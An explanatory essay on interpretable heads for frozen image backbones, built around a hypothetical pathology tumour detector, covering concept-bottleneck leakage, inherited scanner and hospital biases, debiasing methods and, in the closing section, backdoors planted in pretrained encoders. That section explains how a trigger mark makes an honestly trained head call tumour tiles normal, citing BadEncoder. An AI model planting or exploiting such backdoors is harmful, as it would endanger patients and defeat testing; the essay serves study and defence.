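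On real images too, a model can give better answers while its concept scores match their names less well. In Debole and colleagues' test on celebrity photographs, a model with expert labels predicted gender with an F1 score of 0.95 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), and its concept scores had an average AUC of 0.75. A model with labels from CLIP reached an F1 score of 0.99, but its concept AUC was 0.41, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

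### What the scores respond to

Much of the research on concept bottlenecks uses CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with annotations such as "curved beak". In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) tested how well a classifier could identify the species from the annotations alone. With the true annotations for each photograph, their best classifier was right 37.5% of the time, while widely used concept bottleneck models exceed 70%.

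The annotations are noisy because only one crowd worker labelled each photograph, and yes-or-no labels may miss gradations in an image, so 37.5% isn't a strict ceiling. But the gap is large enough to raise the question of what else the models are using.

Part of the answer is how researchers prepare the labels. They usually take a majority vote within each species and give every photograph of that species the same list of concepts, so a bird whose legs are hidden still gets a label for leg colour. These labels agree with the annotations of the individual photographs only about 82% of the time, yet models match them about 95% of the time. A model can do this by identifying the species first and then reporting that species' typical features, which is the reverse of using the concepts to identify the species.

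Saralajew and colleagues varied how much of the photograph could influence each feature to find where the extra information enters. They trained concept layers on different backbones, froze the concept scores, and measured how accurately a linear classifier could predict the species from them. The classifier reached 72% accuracy with a standard backbone, whose features can depend on the whole image, and 43% with a backbone whose features each depend on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels. Accuracy fell to 32% with patches of 17 by 17 pixels and 16% with patches of 9 by 9.

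Concept accuracy fell much less than species accuracy between the standard backbone and the 33-pixel one, from 95.8% to 90.4%, so most of the lost species information was hardly needed to predict the concept labels. The backbones also differ in other ways, so patch size may not explain the whole difference. Training the final task and the concepts together on the 33-pixel backbone raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

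Even when patches are small, a score can use the wrong one. With species-level labels, the highest response fell near the correct part of the bird in 80% of cases for concepts about the head, but in only 18% for concepts about the body. The head is a good clue to the species, so it served as a stand-in for other parts. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body, but still only 8% for the tail and 4% for the legs.

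The most direct test was to blur the part of the bird that a concept refers to. Saralajew and colleagues did this with a concept embedding model, a popular variant that keeps a vector for each concept as well as a visible score. Blurring the part lowered the score by 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.017 for blurring a random area, yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. In the model with 33-pixel patches, blurring the part lowered the score by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, far more than blurring a random area did.

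A score that ignores the beak also undermines the promise that users can correct the model. If the "curved beak" score measures general signs of the species, the final layer has learned to use it that way, so a user who looks at the beak and changes the score unintentionally supplies evidence about the species. In the tumour detector, a pathologist who corrected the "crowded nuclei" score might affect the prediction as if they had changed the stain.

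A heat map that marks the pixels behind each answer may not settle the matter for the company, because the map depends on details of the head as well as on the backbone. *How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) considers heads that choose among classes by comparing their sums. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes all the sums by the same amount, so the answers stay the same, but a map computed from the weights changes. In the paper's example, two heads on one frozen backbone gave identical predictions for every image, but one head's map placed 65.7% of its positive evidence on the right object and the other's placed 11.9% there.

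This ambiguity doesn't affect the tumour detector, which has only one set of weights, but it could affect a head that distinguishes nine tissue types. Training the head to make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class gave better maps in Gairola and colleagues' tests. But even a good map shows only where the evidence is. It could highlight the nuclei without showing whether the product responded to their crowding or their colour.

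### The case for readable heads

The best-known defence of sparse heads predates most of these results. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Madry (2021) fitted sparse linear heads to the features of deep networks and used them to look for errors. The heads remained accurate and helped people identify misleading correlations and explain wrong answers.

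A sparse head makes the tumour detector easier to inspect, even if its features don't have reliable names. The detector uses only three coordinates, so an engineer can look at the tiles with the highest values of each. If the top tiles for one coordinate all come from the same scanner, the engineer can test whether the detector depends on the scanner. A dense head would spread the same dependence over hundreds of coordinates. The method relies on a person noticing the pattern, and they may see crowded nuclei in tiles that the backbone has grouped by stain.

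The concept names can also be accurate. With expert annotations, the concept bottleneck model that Debole and colleagues trained on computer-generated objects reached an average concept AUC of 0.99. Much of the trouble with names comes from trying to avoid the cost of expert annotations, although their expert-trained models also showed leakage on all three datasets.

Defenders also argue that leakage can be harmless or even useful, because a short list of concepts rarely contains everything that matters. A pathology product limited to three concepts, for example, could miss a tumour whose only visible sign isn't among them. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage may be necessary when the list is incomplete, and Debole and colleagues note that it has sometimes made models respond better to users' corrections. Strictness about leakage can also lower accuracy. In Tapli and colleagues'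 tests on ImageNet100, a non-linear concept bottleneck reached 82.3%, or 85.5% with extra guidance from an ordinary linear head, while the linear head alone reached 91.3%.

This defends the product's accuracy better than it defends its explanations. If the tumour detector gets much of its accuracy from information that no concept names, the explanation "mainly because its nuclei are crowded" may be false even when the answer is correct. The company can keep the extra information and still be honest about it, for example by reporting how accurate the product would be if each concept carried only the information its name describes.

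### Rudin's demand for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues against building an opaque model and explaining it afterwards. An explanation that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it is wrong in a tenth of cases and users can't tell which ones, they have little reason to trust it.

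Rudin argues that developers should instead build models that are interpretable from the start, and doubts that this usually reduces accuracy. For example, US courts use COMPAS, a proprietary tool that takes more than 130 factors as input, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from one Florida county, a model with three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS.

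Rudin suggests a policy that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. A milder version would require developers of black boxes to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. Under either rule, the company would have to look for an interpretable tumour detector before selling an opaque one.

The argument is strongest where the inputs already mean something, like age and past offences. A pixel means very little by itself, and Rudin acknowledges that image recognition has no clear definition of interpretability. The image model that Rudin recommends adds a prototype layer to the end of a deep network. It compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities to choose a species. Because the model uses these comparisons to make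 its choice, they are a better explanation than one added later.

But the deep network still determines which parts count as similar. A user can see that the product matched a tile to a known tumour, but not whether the match was based on the nuclei or the stain. So Rudin's own example for images is an interpretable head on an opaque backbone. Fully meeting the demand would require making the backbone interpretable too.

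### Making the backbone readable

The most developed attempt to do this changes the backbone's basic operation. An ordinary unit in a network multiplies its input x by weights w and adds up the products. A B-cos unit also multiplies the result by a power of the cosine of the angle between x and w:

output = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) × (w·x)

With B = 2, an input that points the same way as the weights keeps its full output, while one at 60 degrees to them loses half, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. Training therefore favours weights that resemble the patterns they detect. B-cos networks also leave out the constants that ordinary layers add. For any one image, the whole network then reduces to multiplication by a single matrix, y = W(x)x, so the contributions of the pixels add up exactly to the output.

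Developers used to have to train such networks from scratch, but Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) convert existing ones in *B-cosification*. They rewrite the first layer to accept a second, inverted copy of the colours, set B to 2, remove the constants, and fine-tune the network to recover its accuracy. Conversion raised one small image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 71.5%. In a test on grids of several images, the share of its evidence that fell on the right image rose from 21.4% to 87.6%. A stronger network's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 77.3%. They also converted a version of CLIP, which stayed competitive with the original but didn't fully match it.

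For the tumour detector, this would replace an approximate heat map with each pixel's exact contribution. It would also require the weights, a large image collection and full fine-tuning, and the company would no longer be using the backbone that others had tested. The matrix W(x) is different for every tile, so it doesn't give a general rule. Like any map of pixels, it also doesn't show whether dark or crowded nuclei produced the score.

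Other researchers leave the backbone unchanged and look for the parts responsible for a particular behaviour. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, examined a CLIP model's 384 attention heads, which are small units inside a transformer that pass information between patches and are unrelated to the head h. They looked for attention heads whose output was more similar to CLIP's vectors for words such as "woman" than to its vectors for occupations, and found four candidates.

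Replacing the output of those four units with its average reduced a measure of gender disparity from 0.381 to 0.362 and slightly improved accuracy. Replacing random units from the same layers made no difference on average. This comparison slightly favours the four units, because the researchers tuned their selection on the same disparity measure. The disparity shifted as well as shrank, with the model becoming better at recognising doctors and worse at recognising nurses. For age, the same method found no small set of units that mattered much. Yasser and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to diagnose bias, not to remove it.

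A simpler method applies the classifier normally used on the summary vector to the vector of each image patch. In an image containing an elephant, the patches on the elephant should get the highest "elephant" scores. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested this on dozens of vision transformers. The object scored higher than the background in about 98% of images for a standard classifier, but in only 2–4% for the original CLIP models, so the CLIP maps usually highlight the background instead of the object.

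Results for DINOv2, the starting point for OpenMidnight, ranged from 41% to 98% across versions. Schaffer and colleagues also prove that a very simple transformer can implement the same optimal rule in infinitely many ways, some with correct maps and some with inverted ones. A developer therefore can't infer from a backbone's accuracy that this method will work on it.

Work on single neurons has been more encouraging. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if one counts positive and negative activations separately. This disputes the usual view that a neuron mixes unrelated concepts, which would make it hopeless to read a network one neuron at a time. Anthropic (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability*, found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts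 at once. If pathology backbones are similar, engineers could trace a score for "crowded nuclei" back to units with recognisable jobs. Cammarata's estimate comes from a language model, though, and knowing each neuron's main job is still far from knowing how the neurons combine to produce z.

Anthropic's interpretability team no longer makes a full explanation its main aim. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and that the team will concentrate on safety work that can bring benefits within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text already support some of Anthropic's monitors, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Neel Nanda describes a similar change in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, where researchers judge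 progress by tasks they can test on today's models. The company could run a test of this kind without understanding the rest of the backbone, by blurring the nuclei in a few hundred tiles and checking whether the "crowded nuclei" score falls.

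## Biases a head inherits from its backbone

If the "crowded nuclei" score hardly falls when the company blurs the nuclei, the score depends on something else. That dependence may come from the company's own slides, as in the example of the laboratory that stains darkly, or from the backbone. A bias is inherited if a dependence on an irrelevant or protected feature enters the finished model through f.

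Suppose one brand of scanner gives tiles a slight blue tint. The backbone may record the tint in z, so a probe could identify the scanner that made a tile. That alone doesn't affect any diagnosis, because the head may not use the tint. The head uses the tint if changing only the tint changes the score. The bias harms patients if, say, the product misses more tumours at hospitals that own this scanner.

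A probe on z can show that the representation contains a feature. Showing that the head uses the feature requires an experiment on the inputs or a carefully arranged test set, and showing harm requires data on what happened to people. Most of the research is about whether the representation contains a feature and whether the head uses it, and readers can easily mistake evidence that a feature is present for evidence of harm.

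### The yellow square

A planted pattern makes an inherited bias easy to trace. Gu and colleagues (2017) found that a pattern planted in a backbone's training data still affected models fine-tuned from that backbone. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) added a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, left the labels unchanged, and trained a backbone on the result. They adapted this backbone, and a clean one for comparison, to other image tasks whose training images contained no square. For each adapted model, they measured how often adding the square to a correctly classified image caused the model to misclassify it.

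When they trained only the last layer, as the company did for the tumour detector, the square caused errors across the whole range of tasks. The effect was weaker but still present when they let all layers change. Its persistence may be partly specific to the network they used, because most of the other designs they tried resisted the square after full fine-tuning.

Marking more of the dog photographs made the original model more sensitive to the square but had no clear effect on the models built from it. A small share of marked photographs was enough for the bias to transfer, so an upstream developer can't dismiss a misleading pattern just because it is rare in the training data.

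Salman and colleagues also tested whether a downstream developer who knows about the square could train away the bias it causes. They added the square at random to the new training images, equally often in every class, so that it gave no information about the correct class. This removed the bias when all layers were trained, but some of it remained when only the last layer was.

Naturally occurring features behaved similarly. In one test, the researchers trained a backbone to tell old faces from young ones, using 4,000 old men and 4,000 young women but only 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women. They then adapted it with photographs of women only, half of them young and half old. The resulting model was still more likely to call a man old and a woman young. Retraining the last layer on a set that also included men, balanced by age, didn't remove the bias either. The strength of this correction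 is unclear because the main text describes the set as half men and the appendix as 20% men.

In another test, Salman and colleagues used a backbone trained to tell dogs from cats on photographs in which people appeared only with dogs. They then adapted it using 485 photographs of dogs and 485 of cats, none of which included people. The presence of a person still affected the model's answer, whether they had retrained one layer or all of them.

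The last experiment involved no planting or selection. Standard ImageNet backbones associate a chain-like pattern with fences and a yellow circle with tennis balls. Salman and colleagues adapted such a backbone to CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, none of which is a fence or a tennis ball. When they drew the chain pattern over the test images, the model's predictions shifted heavily towards one class, and the yellow circle also skewed them. Both effects appeared with last-layer training and with full fine-tuning, but not in models trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch. The paper presents most of its results as graphs without exact values, so the direction of these effects is clearer than their size.

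### Why a new head corrects so little

Salman and colleagues explain the persistence of bias with a linear model. In logistic regression, each training step changes the weights by a multiple of

(p − t) x

where x is the training input, p is the predicted probability and t is the correct answer, 0 or 1. Suppose a model starts with weights (1, 4), and every new training input has a zero in second place. The second weight then stays at 4 however long training lasts. If there are fewer training examples than coordinates, some direction of this kind always exists. New data can only correct a dependence on something that varies in the new data.

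A new head on a frozen backbone has no old weights to preserve, so its bias has to come through z. Suppose that the first coordinate adds together the crowding of the nuclei, n, and the darkness of the stain, d:

z₁ = n + d

If z₁ = n + d and another coordinate measures darkness alone, so that z₂ = d, a head with weights 1 and −1 computes n exactly. Training on tiles in which darkness varies independently of the diagnosis would push the head towards those weights. But if no other coordinate carries information about darkness, any head that uses n through z₁ uses d to the same degree, and balanced data can't help it separate the two. Full fine-tuning can change the backbone f until z₁ measures n alone.

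Sparsity probably makes this worse, because cancelling the darkness requires an additional nonzero weight, on z₂, and training a sparse head discourages such weights. So although a sparse head is the lightest and most readable way to adapt a backbone, it is also the weakest way to correct one. The company could switch to full fine-tuning, but that would change the backbone, which nobody can read.

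### Correcting the bias with new data

Full fine-tuning can work well with quite small changes to the data. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) built a strongly biased backbone by training it only to tell men from women. They then fine-tuned all its layers to recognise 11 other attributes in photographs of faces, using 1,024 photographs for each attribute. For seven of the attributes, the fine-tuned model was no more biased than a model built on one of three comparison backbones. For the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes), it was more biased.

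A head was more likely to inherit its backbone's bias when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the new data, when the attribute was harder to see than gender, and when there were few new photographs. The backbone stopped mattering at about 512 photographs for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags.

Wang and Russakovsky changed the mix of training photographs to correct the bias. In their main test, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags, and a model built on a popular backbone wrongly reported eye bags on men more often than on women, by 46 percentage points. Raising the women's share to 30% in only the training set cut the gap to 27 points and left the AUC at 0.88. At 40%, the gap was 5 points and the AUC was 0.85. When they reweighted the existing photographs instead of collecting new ones, moving from 20% to 30% cut the gap from 45 points to 34.

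The same approach helped with objects that a backbone had rarely seen. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned an ImageNet backbone on 128 photographs, a tenth of them from a collection of household objects from around the world, and it recognised 8.4% of the objects in that collection. A backbone trained on more geographically varied images reached 13.1%. Replacing about 13 of the other photographs with ones from the collection, so that it supplied a fifth of the 128, raised the ImageNet backbone's score to 21.7%.

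Wang and Russakovsky attribute the difference between their conclusion and Salman and colleagues' to layer freezing. But both groups found that a bias can survive full fine-tuning when the new data don't contradict it, and both corrected it by fine-tuning all layers on data that did contradict it.

However, retraining only the last layer can help models overcome misleading correlations, as Kirichenko and colleagues found in work cited by Wang and Russakovsky. In the comparable experiment, those researchers had about 130,000 photographs of faces, so a company with a few thousand labelled tiles is in a weaker position.

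### Studies in which little bias transferred

Some research on language models suggests that the backbone hardly affects the final model's bias. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed. The model recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when the original biography used "he" as when it used "she". This ratio stayed about the same however much gender information the researchers removed from RoBERTa's word representations before fine-tuning. A network with no pretraining showed a very similar pattern across the 28 occupations (correlation 0.93).

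The fine-tuning data explained most of the disparity. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the model's relative success on them. Reducing the backbone's bias by as much as the treatment did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%. In a second task, detecting toxic comments, the backbone mattered somewhat more, but still less than the fine-tuning data.

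When Steed and colleagues balanced the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation, the pretrained model's disparities barely changed (correlation 0.94 before and after). This seems to contradict Wang and Russakovsky, who got good results from a similar step. Steed and colleagues suggest that the counts are only a stand-in for the real bias in the data. For example, biographies of female and male surgeons may still differ in wording even when there are equal numbers of each.

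An upstream developer can still reduce some of the bias that a head inherits. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa to detect hate speech while penalising it for relying on words such as "muslim". They then replaced the head and fine-tuned the encoder on new examples without the penalty. On test sentences that mention particular groups, a measure of uneven false alarms was 10.0, compared with 17.7 when neither stage included the penalty. Applying the penalty in the final training itself lowered it more, to 4.8.

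*From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough negative result for image backbones. The study connected ten CLIP models, similar in ability but different in social bias, to the same language model so that each could answer questions about images and write captions. It trained only a small connector between the two networks and kept both frozen. It then compared bias before and after the connection for 28 combinations of measures and protected attributes. None of the rank correlations was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

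With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Ramos and colleagues offer an explanation for the null result. The connector has to translate every CLIP model's output into vectors that the same language model can use, and this made the ten systems more alike, raising their average similarity from 0.940 to 0.994.

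Several differences between the experiments help explain the conflicting results. Salman and colleagues tested whether one known bias in one backbone reaches the finished model, while Ramos and colleagues tested whether more biased backbones lead to more biased products. If all ten CLIP models carried the same stereotype to the same degree, every product could inherit it without any correlation between backbone bias and product bias.

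The amount of adaptation also differed. The connector is a small non-linear network trained on more than 558,000 captioned images, and Steed and colleagues fine-tuned a whole language model on over 400,000 biographies. Both methods can overwrite far more than a linear head trained on a few thousand tiles. A developer can also adapt a language model with a written prompt, which changes no weights. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* reports that gender bias does carry over under prompting, in contrast to the earlier results on fine-tuning.

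Finally, the new data can contain the same bias as the backbone. Biographies on the web reflect the same society as the text that RoBERTa learned from, so removing the bias from one source leaves it in the other. In the yellow-square experiment, the new training images contained no yellow squares, so the bias could only have come from the backbone. The tumour detector has a small linear head, a frozen backbone and limited data, so it most resembles the last-layer experiments of Salman and colleagues.

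### Hospitals and scanners in medical backbones

Many of a backbone's biases depend on decisions that only the upstream developer can make. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, measured social associations in 131 CLIP models. The choice of pretraining data predicted these associations best, while network design mattered little. Models trained on data filtered to improve performance tended to show stronger bias.

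In pathology, the best-documented unwanted feature is the hospital a slide came from. A backbone trained to distinguish images also learns differences in how hospitals prepare, stain and scan tissue. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public backbones on 2,000 tiles from five hospitals, covering five types of cancer. Linear classifiers identified the hospital with 93–99% accuracy and the type of cancer with 69–83% accuracy.

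De Jong and colleagues also looked at which tiles the backbones place close together. For each tile, they took the 50 nearest others in the space of representations and computed a robustness index:

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same hospital)

R is the number of neighbours that share a tile's cancer type divided by the number that share its hospital, with both counts summed over all tiles. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2. UNI2-h and the first Virchow both scored 0.93, and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

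To see how information about the hospital in the representations can affect a decision, the researchers examined the mistakes of a classifier that gives each tile the most common label among its nearest neighbours. If the hospital made no difference, about 20% of the misleading neighbours would have come from the same hospital as the tile. With Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did.

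Linear and other trained heads can also rely on which hospital a sample came from. *Unveiling Institution-Specific Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed this by rearranging the training and test data. In the harshest arrangement, each hospital supplied only one class of cancer for training, and the test set reversed the pairing, so a hospital that had supplied only class A now supplied only class B. A model that used only the tissue would do about as well as before, while one that used only the hospital would get every test sample wrong.

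| Task | Backbone | Accuracy with an ordinary split | Accuracy with the pairing reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of lung cancer, single tiles | UNI | 74% | 45% |
| Type of lung cancer, single tiles | Prov-GigaPath | 90% | 58% |
| Type of soft-tissue cancer, whole slides | UNI | 94% | 22% |
| IDH1 gene mutation in brain tumours, whole slides | Virchow | 89% | 19% |

The last two tasks have two possible answers, so guessing would give about 50%. Accuracies near 20% mean that the heads had mainly learned to recognise hospitals. Lin and colleagues point out that this arrangement is extreme. When they trained on hospitals that each supplied both classes and tested on new hospitals, UNI's accuracy on the lung tiles fell from 89% to 85%. The extreme case is still relevant to rare diseases, where one hospital may supply most of the examples of a diagnosis.

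The way a developer trains the backbone affects how much its features reveal about which hospital an image came from. Lin and colleagues trained the same small network twice on the same images, once without labels, as is usual for pathology backbones, and once with cancer type as the label. A classifier using features from the network trained without labels could identify which of 12 hospitals a lung tile came from 79% of the time, compared with 68% for the network trained with labels.

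Probing a backbone for scanner information does little to predict whether it will fail on blood-cell images. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, August 2026) compared 15 frozen backbones on four collections of white blood cell images from different laboratories and imaging systems. In each of the 11 backbones tested for scanner information, a linear probe identified the source of the image with 99.0–100% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%. The probe did almost as well among cells of a single type, so it wasn't relying only on differences in the mix of cells.

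Linear heads on all 15 backbones had macro-F1 scores (F1 averaged over the cell types) between 0.98 and 0.997 on new images from the collection that supplied the training data. On the other three collections, scores fell by 34–72%. DinoBloom-L, the best backbone on the original collection, came tenth on one of the others with 0.55, while RedDino came first with 0.70.

The accuracy of the scanner probe had almost no correlation with these losses (−0.09). This isn't surprising, because the probe was nearly perfect for every backbone, so its accuracy barely varied. A developer therefore can't choose a safe backbone by checking whether it contains scanner information. The collections also differ in stains and laboratory procedures, so the losses aren't due to scanners alone.

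Even so, there is evidence that the heads used this information. When Sharma and Tapadiva removed the three directions in z that best separated the collections and retrained the heads, macro-F1 on the other collections rose by 0.063 on average, with no loss on the training collection. The gain was 0.145 for one general image backbone but at most 0.05 for the DinoBloom models, so most of the DinoBloom models' losses on other collections must have another cause.

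### Removing a bias from frozen features

The company could try to remove a known bias without changing the backbone. In pathology, the obvious step is to standardise the stain colours before the tile enters f. Lin and colleagues found that this helps only in some cases. On kidney tiles with the hospital pairing reversed, it raised accuracy from 52% to 64% with Prov-GigaPath but lowered it from 72% to 59% with UNI. Slides from different hospitals also differ in ways other than stain.

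Another option is to correct z. A new scanner tends to shift the average representation, so a developer can estimate the shift from unlabelled images and subtract it. But the average also depends on which cells are in the batch. Sharma and Tapadiva found that the ordinary correction lowered macro-F1 by 0.07–0.08 when the batch contained a realistic majority of neutrophils. Their own version, which first guesses each cell's type and weights all types equally, raised macro-F1 by 0.059 on average, only a small part of what the heads lost on the new collections.

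A more ambitious method removes the direction in z that represents the bias. De Jong and colleagues doubt that this can work cleanly for hospitals. Different hospitals treat different patients, so the direction that represents the hospital probably overlaps with directions that represent disease.

*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, October 2026) provides strong evidence of this problem and a partial solution. The study used frozen CLIP features and UrbanCars, a set of vehicle photographs with two misleading clues, the background and an object next to the vehicle. It measured accuracy on the worst group, here the photographs in which both clues point to the wrong answer. An ordinary linear head scored 38.7%. Three published methods that ask a language model to guess the bias, and then remove the matching directions, did worse, scoring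 between 3.2% and 11.3%.

Wrong guesses about the biases only partly explain the low scores. When the researchers gave two of the methods the true biases, those methods' scores rose to 17.7% and 21.0%, still well below those of the untreated head. The directions for the two clues overlap (cosine 0.58), so removing one leaves part of the other behind, and the head may then rely more on what is left. Removing both can also delete information that the head needs to recognise the vehicle.

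The method that Mertia and colleagues propose doesn't require anyone to name the bias. It starts from pairs of training images that have different labels but very similar representations. On UrbanCars, 94.8% of these pairs shared at least one of the misleading clues, compared with 18.1% of all pairs with different labels. The method then learns a matrix W that pushes such pairs apart and pulls together images of the same class that are far from each other. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity of Wzᵢ and Wzⱼ, training minimises

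average of max(0, sᵢⱼ − a) over the similar pairs + average of max(0, c − sᵢⱼ) over the distant pairs

where a and c are limits beyond which a pair no longer counts. A new linear head on Wz scored 81.2% on the worst group, and its overall accuracy rose from 81.2% to 90.6%.

This result is a reason to be less pessimistic about last-layer training. As with linear concept layers, a matrix followed by a linear head amounts to a single linear head, apart from any rescaling of the vectors in between. The frozen features therefore already contained enough information for a much fairer linear head, which ordinary training had failed to find. On UrbanCars, CLIP's representation evidently resembles the case where a second coordinate lets the head cancel the darkness of the stain. The tumour detector's head would become harder to read, though, because multiplying by W, which has about 590,000 entries,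 would generally turn a head with three nonzero weights into one with hundreds.

The method also depends on counterexamples. A similar pair with different labels contains one image that follows the misleading pattern and one that breaks it. If every dark tile in the company's collection shows tumour, there are no such pairs for the darkness of the stain. On a set of faces, the new method reached 84.0% on the worst group, compared with 78.0% for an ordinary head, when 0.5% of the training images broke the pattern. When 5% broke it, the figures were 95.9% and 92.0%. The ordinary head gained 14 points from the extra counterexamples, more than the new method added at either level.

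If the company is willing to change the backbone, it can use an adapter, which is lighter than full fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues added low-rank adapters to UNI and trained them with the diagnostic labels, on data that still paired each hospital with a single class. When tested with that pairing reversed, accuracy rose from 45% to 65% on lung tiles and from 72% to 85% on kidney tiles, even though the training data reinforced the bias. The lung result remained below the 74% that UNI reached with an ordinary split.

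### What a downstream developer can find in its own data

If the company has recorded the scanner and hospital for each tile, it can train a probe to predict them from z. Almost any medical backbone will contain this information, so a positive result mainly helps the company choose which features to test next.

A better test is to scan the same slides on two scanners and compare the scores. The tissue is identical, so any systematic difference comes from the scanning. The company can also leave out one hospital at a time during training and test on it, or rearrange its tiles as Lin and colleagues did. Like any end-to-end test, these don't require anyone to interpret f.

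The company can also investigate where a dependence comes from by swapping the backbone while keeping its tiles and training method fixed. A dependence that appears with only one backbone probably comes from that backbone. A dependence that appears with all of them is harder to trace, because it might come from the company's own slides or from a bias that the backbones share. All ten backbones that de Jong and colleagues tested recorded the hospital.

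All of these tests require the feature to vary in the company's data. If every slide came from one scanner, the company can't measure the effect of using another. In the experiment with the yellow square, an ordinary test on the new task would have found nothing wrong, because the square never appeared in the test data. The company's tests can miss a trigger that an attacker plants for the same reason.

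A feature can also be too rare to test. If the company has only 20 independent tiles from a certain scanner and the detector gets them all right, the error rate for that scanner could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Averages can also hide poor results on such groups. Ramos and colleagues found that the CLIP model with the fourth-lowest gender bias across a whole image collection had the highest bias on photographs containing guitars.

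The product's confidence scores give little warning of errors on unfamiliar images. In the blood-cell study, the average gap between the heads' confidence and their accuracy was 0.4 percentage points on familiar images and 35 points on the other collections. Unlabelled images from a new hospital don't reliably show which backbone to choose either. Selecting backbones by one statistic that Sharma and Tapadiva computed from such images gave the best one when all cell types were equally common, but with realistic mixtures it gave backbones whose macro-F1 was 0.25–0.37 below the best.

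Harm to people is the hardest thing for the company to measure. It can't compare error rates by ethnicity, for example, if its slides arrive without that information, and it usually doesn't learn what happened to the patients. The hospital is more likely to have both kinds of information. It can run the detector on a few hundred past cases from its own scanner, with known diagnoses, before it relies on a score for a new patient.

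## Backdoors a head inherits from its backbone

A test on past cases can show that the detector performs poorly on images from a hospital's scanner, but it will almost certainly miss a backdoor, because past slides are very unlikely to contain the trigger. For example, if someone has altered the pathology backbone so that a small mark in the corner of a tile makes the head classify tumour tissue as normal, the detector will still work as well on unmarked tiles as it would with a clean backbone.

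Usually, nobody puts a bias in a backbone on purpose. A backbone picks up a scanner's tint, for example, because the tint was in its training images. The same tint appears on ordinary slides, so a sufficiently varied test can expose the bias. Someone who plants a backdoor chooses both the trigger and its effect, and can pick a trigger that never occurs by accident. The yellow square in the bias experiments is an intermediate case, because researchers planted it but didn't choose which wrong answers it would cause.

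### Why an honestly trained head passes it on

In the usual attack on a backbone, f gives every image that contains the trigger nearly the same representation as an example of the attacker's target class. Suppose that class is "no tumour". The downstream developer trains a head on clean, correctly labelled images, and the head learns that representations in a certain region mean "no tumour". When a tumour tile contains the trigger, f maps it into that region. The head then labels the tile "no tumour", which is wrong for the tile but correct for the vector the head received.

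The tumour tile from the earlier example had a sum s of 1.35 and a probability of 0.79. With the mark in the tile's corner, the three products might become 0.20, −0.50 and 0.10. Adding the constant of −1.5 gives a sum of −1.7 and a probability of about 0.15. The weights haven't changed and the arithmetic is right, so a person who inspects the head will find nothing wrong. The robustness proof doesn't help either, because the wrong answer has a margin of about 2.5, larger than the correct answer's 2.0.

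Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) found in *BadEncoder* that a classifier trained honestly on a backdoored backbone put 99.73% of triggered images in the attacker's class, compared with 10.38% for one trained on a clean backbone. The two classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, at 76.18% and 76.14%. Both heads were small networks with two hidden layers, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the type of head.

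*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) later measured a backdoor's effect on the representations themselves. It compared the representations of 1,024 random images by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Adding the trigger raised the average similarity from 0.22 to 0.29 with a clean backbone and from 0.24 to 0.99 with a backdoored one, so a head on the backdoored backbone could hardly tell the triggered images apart.

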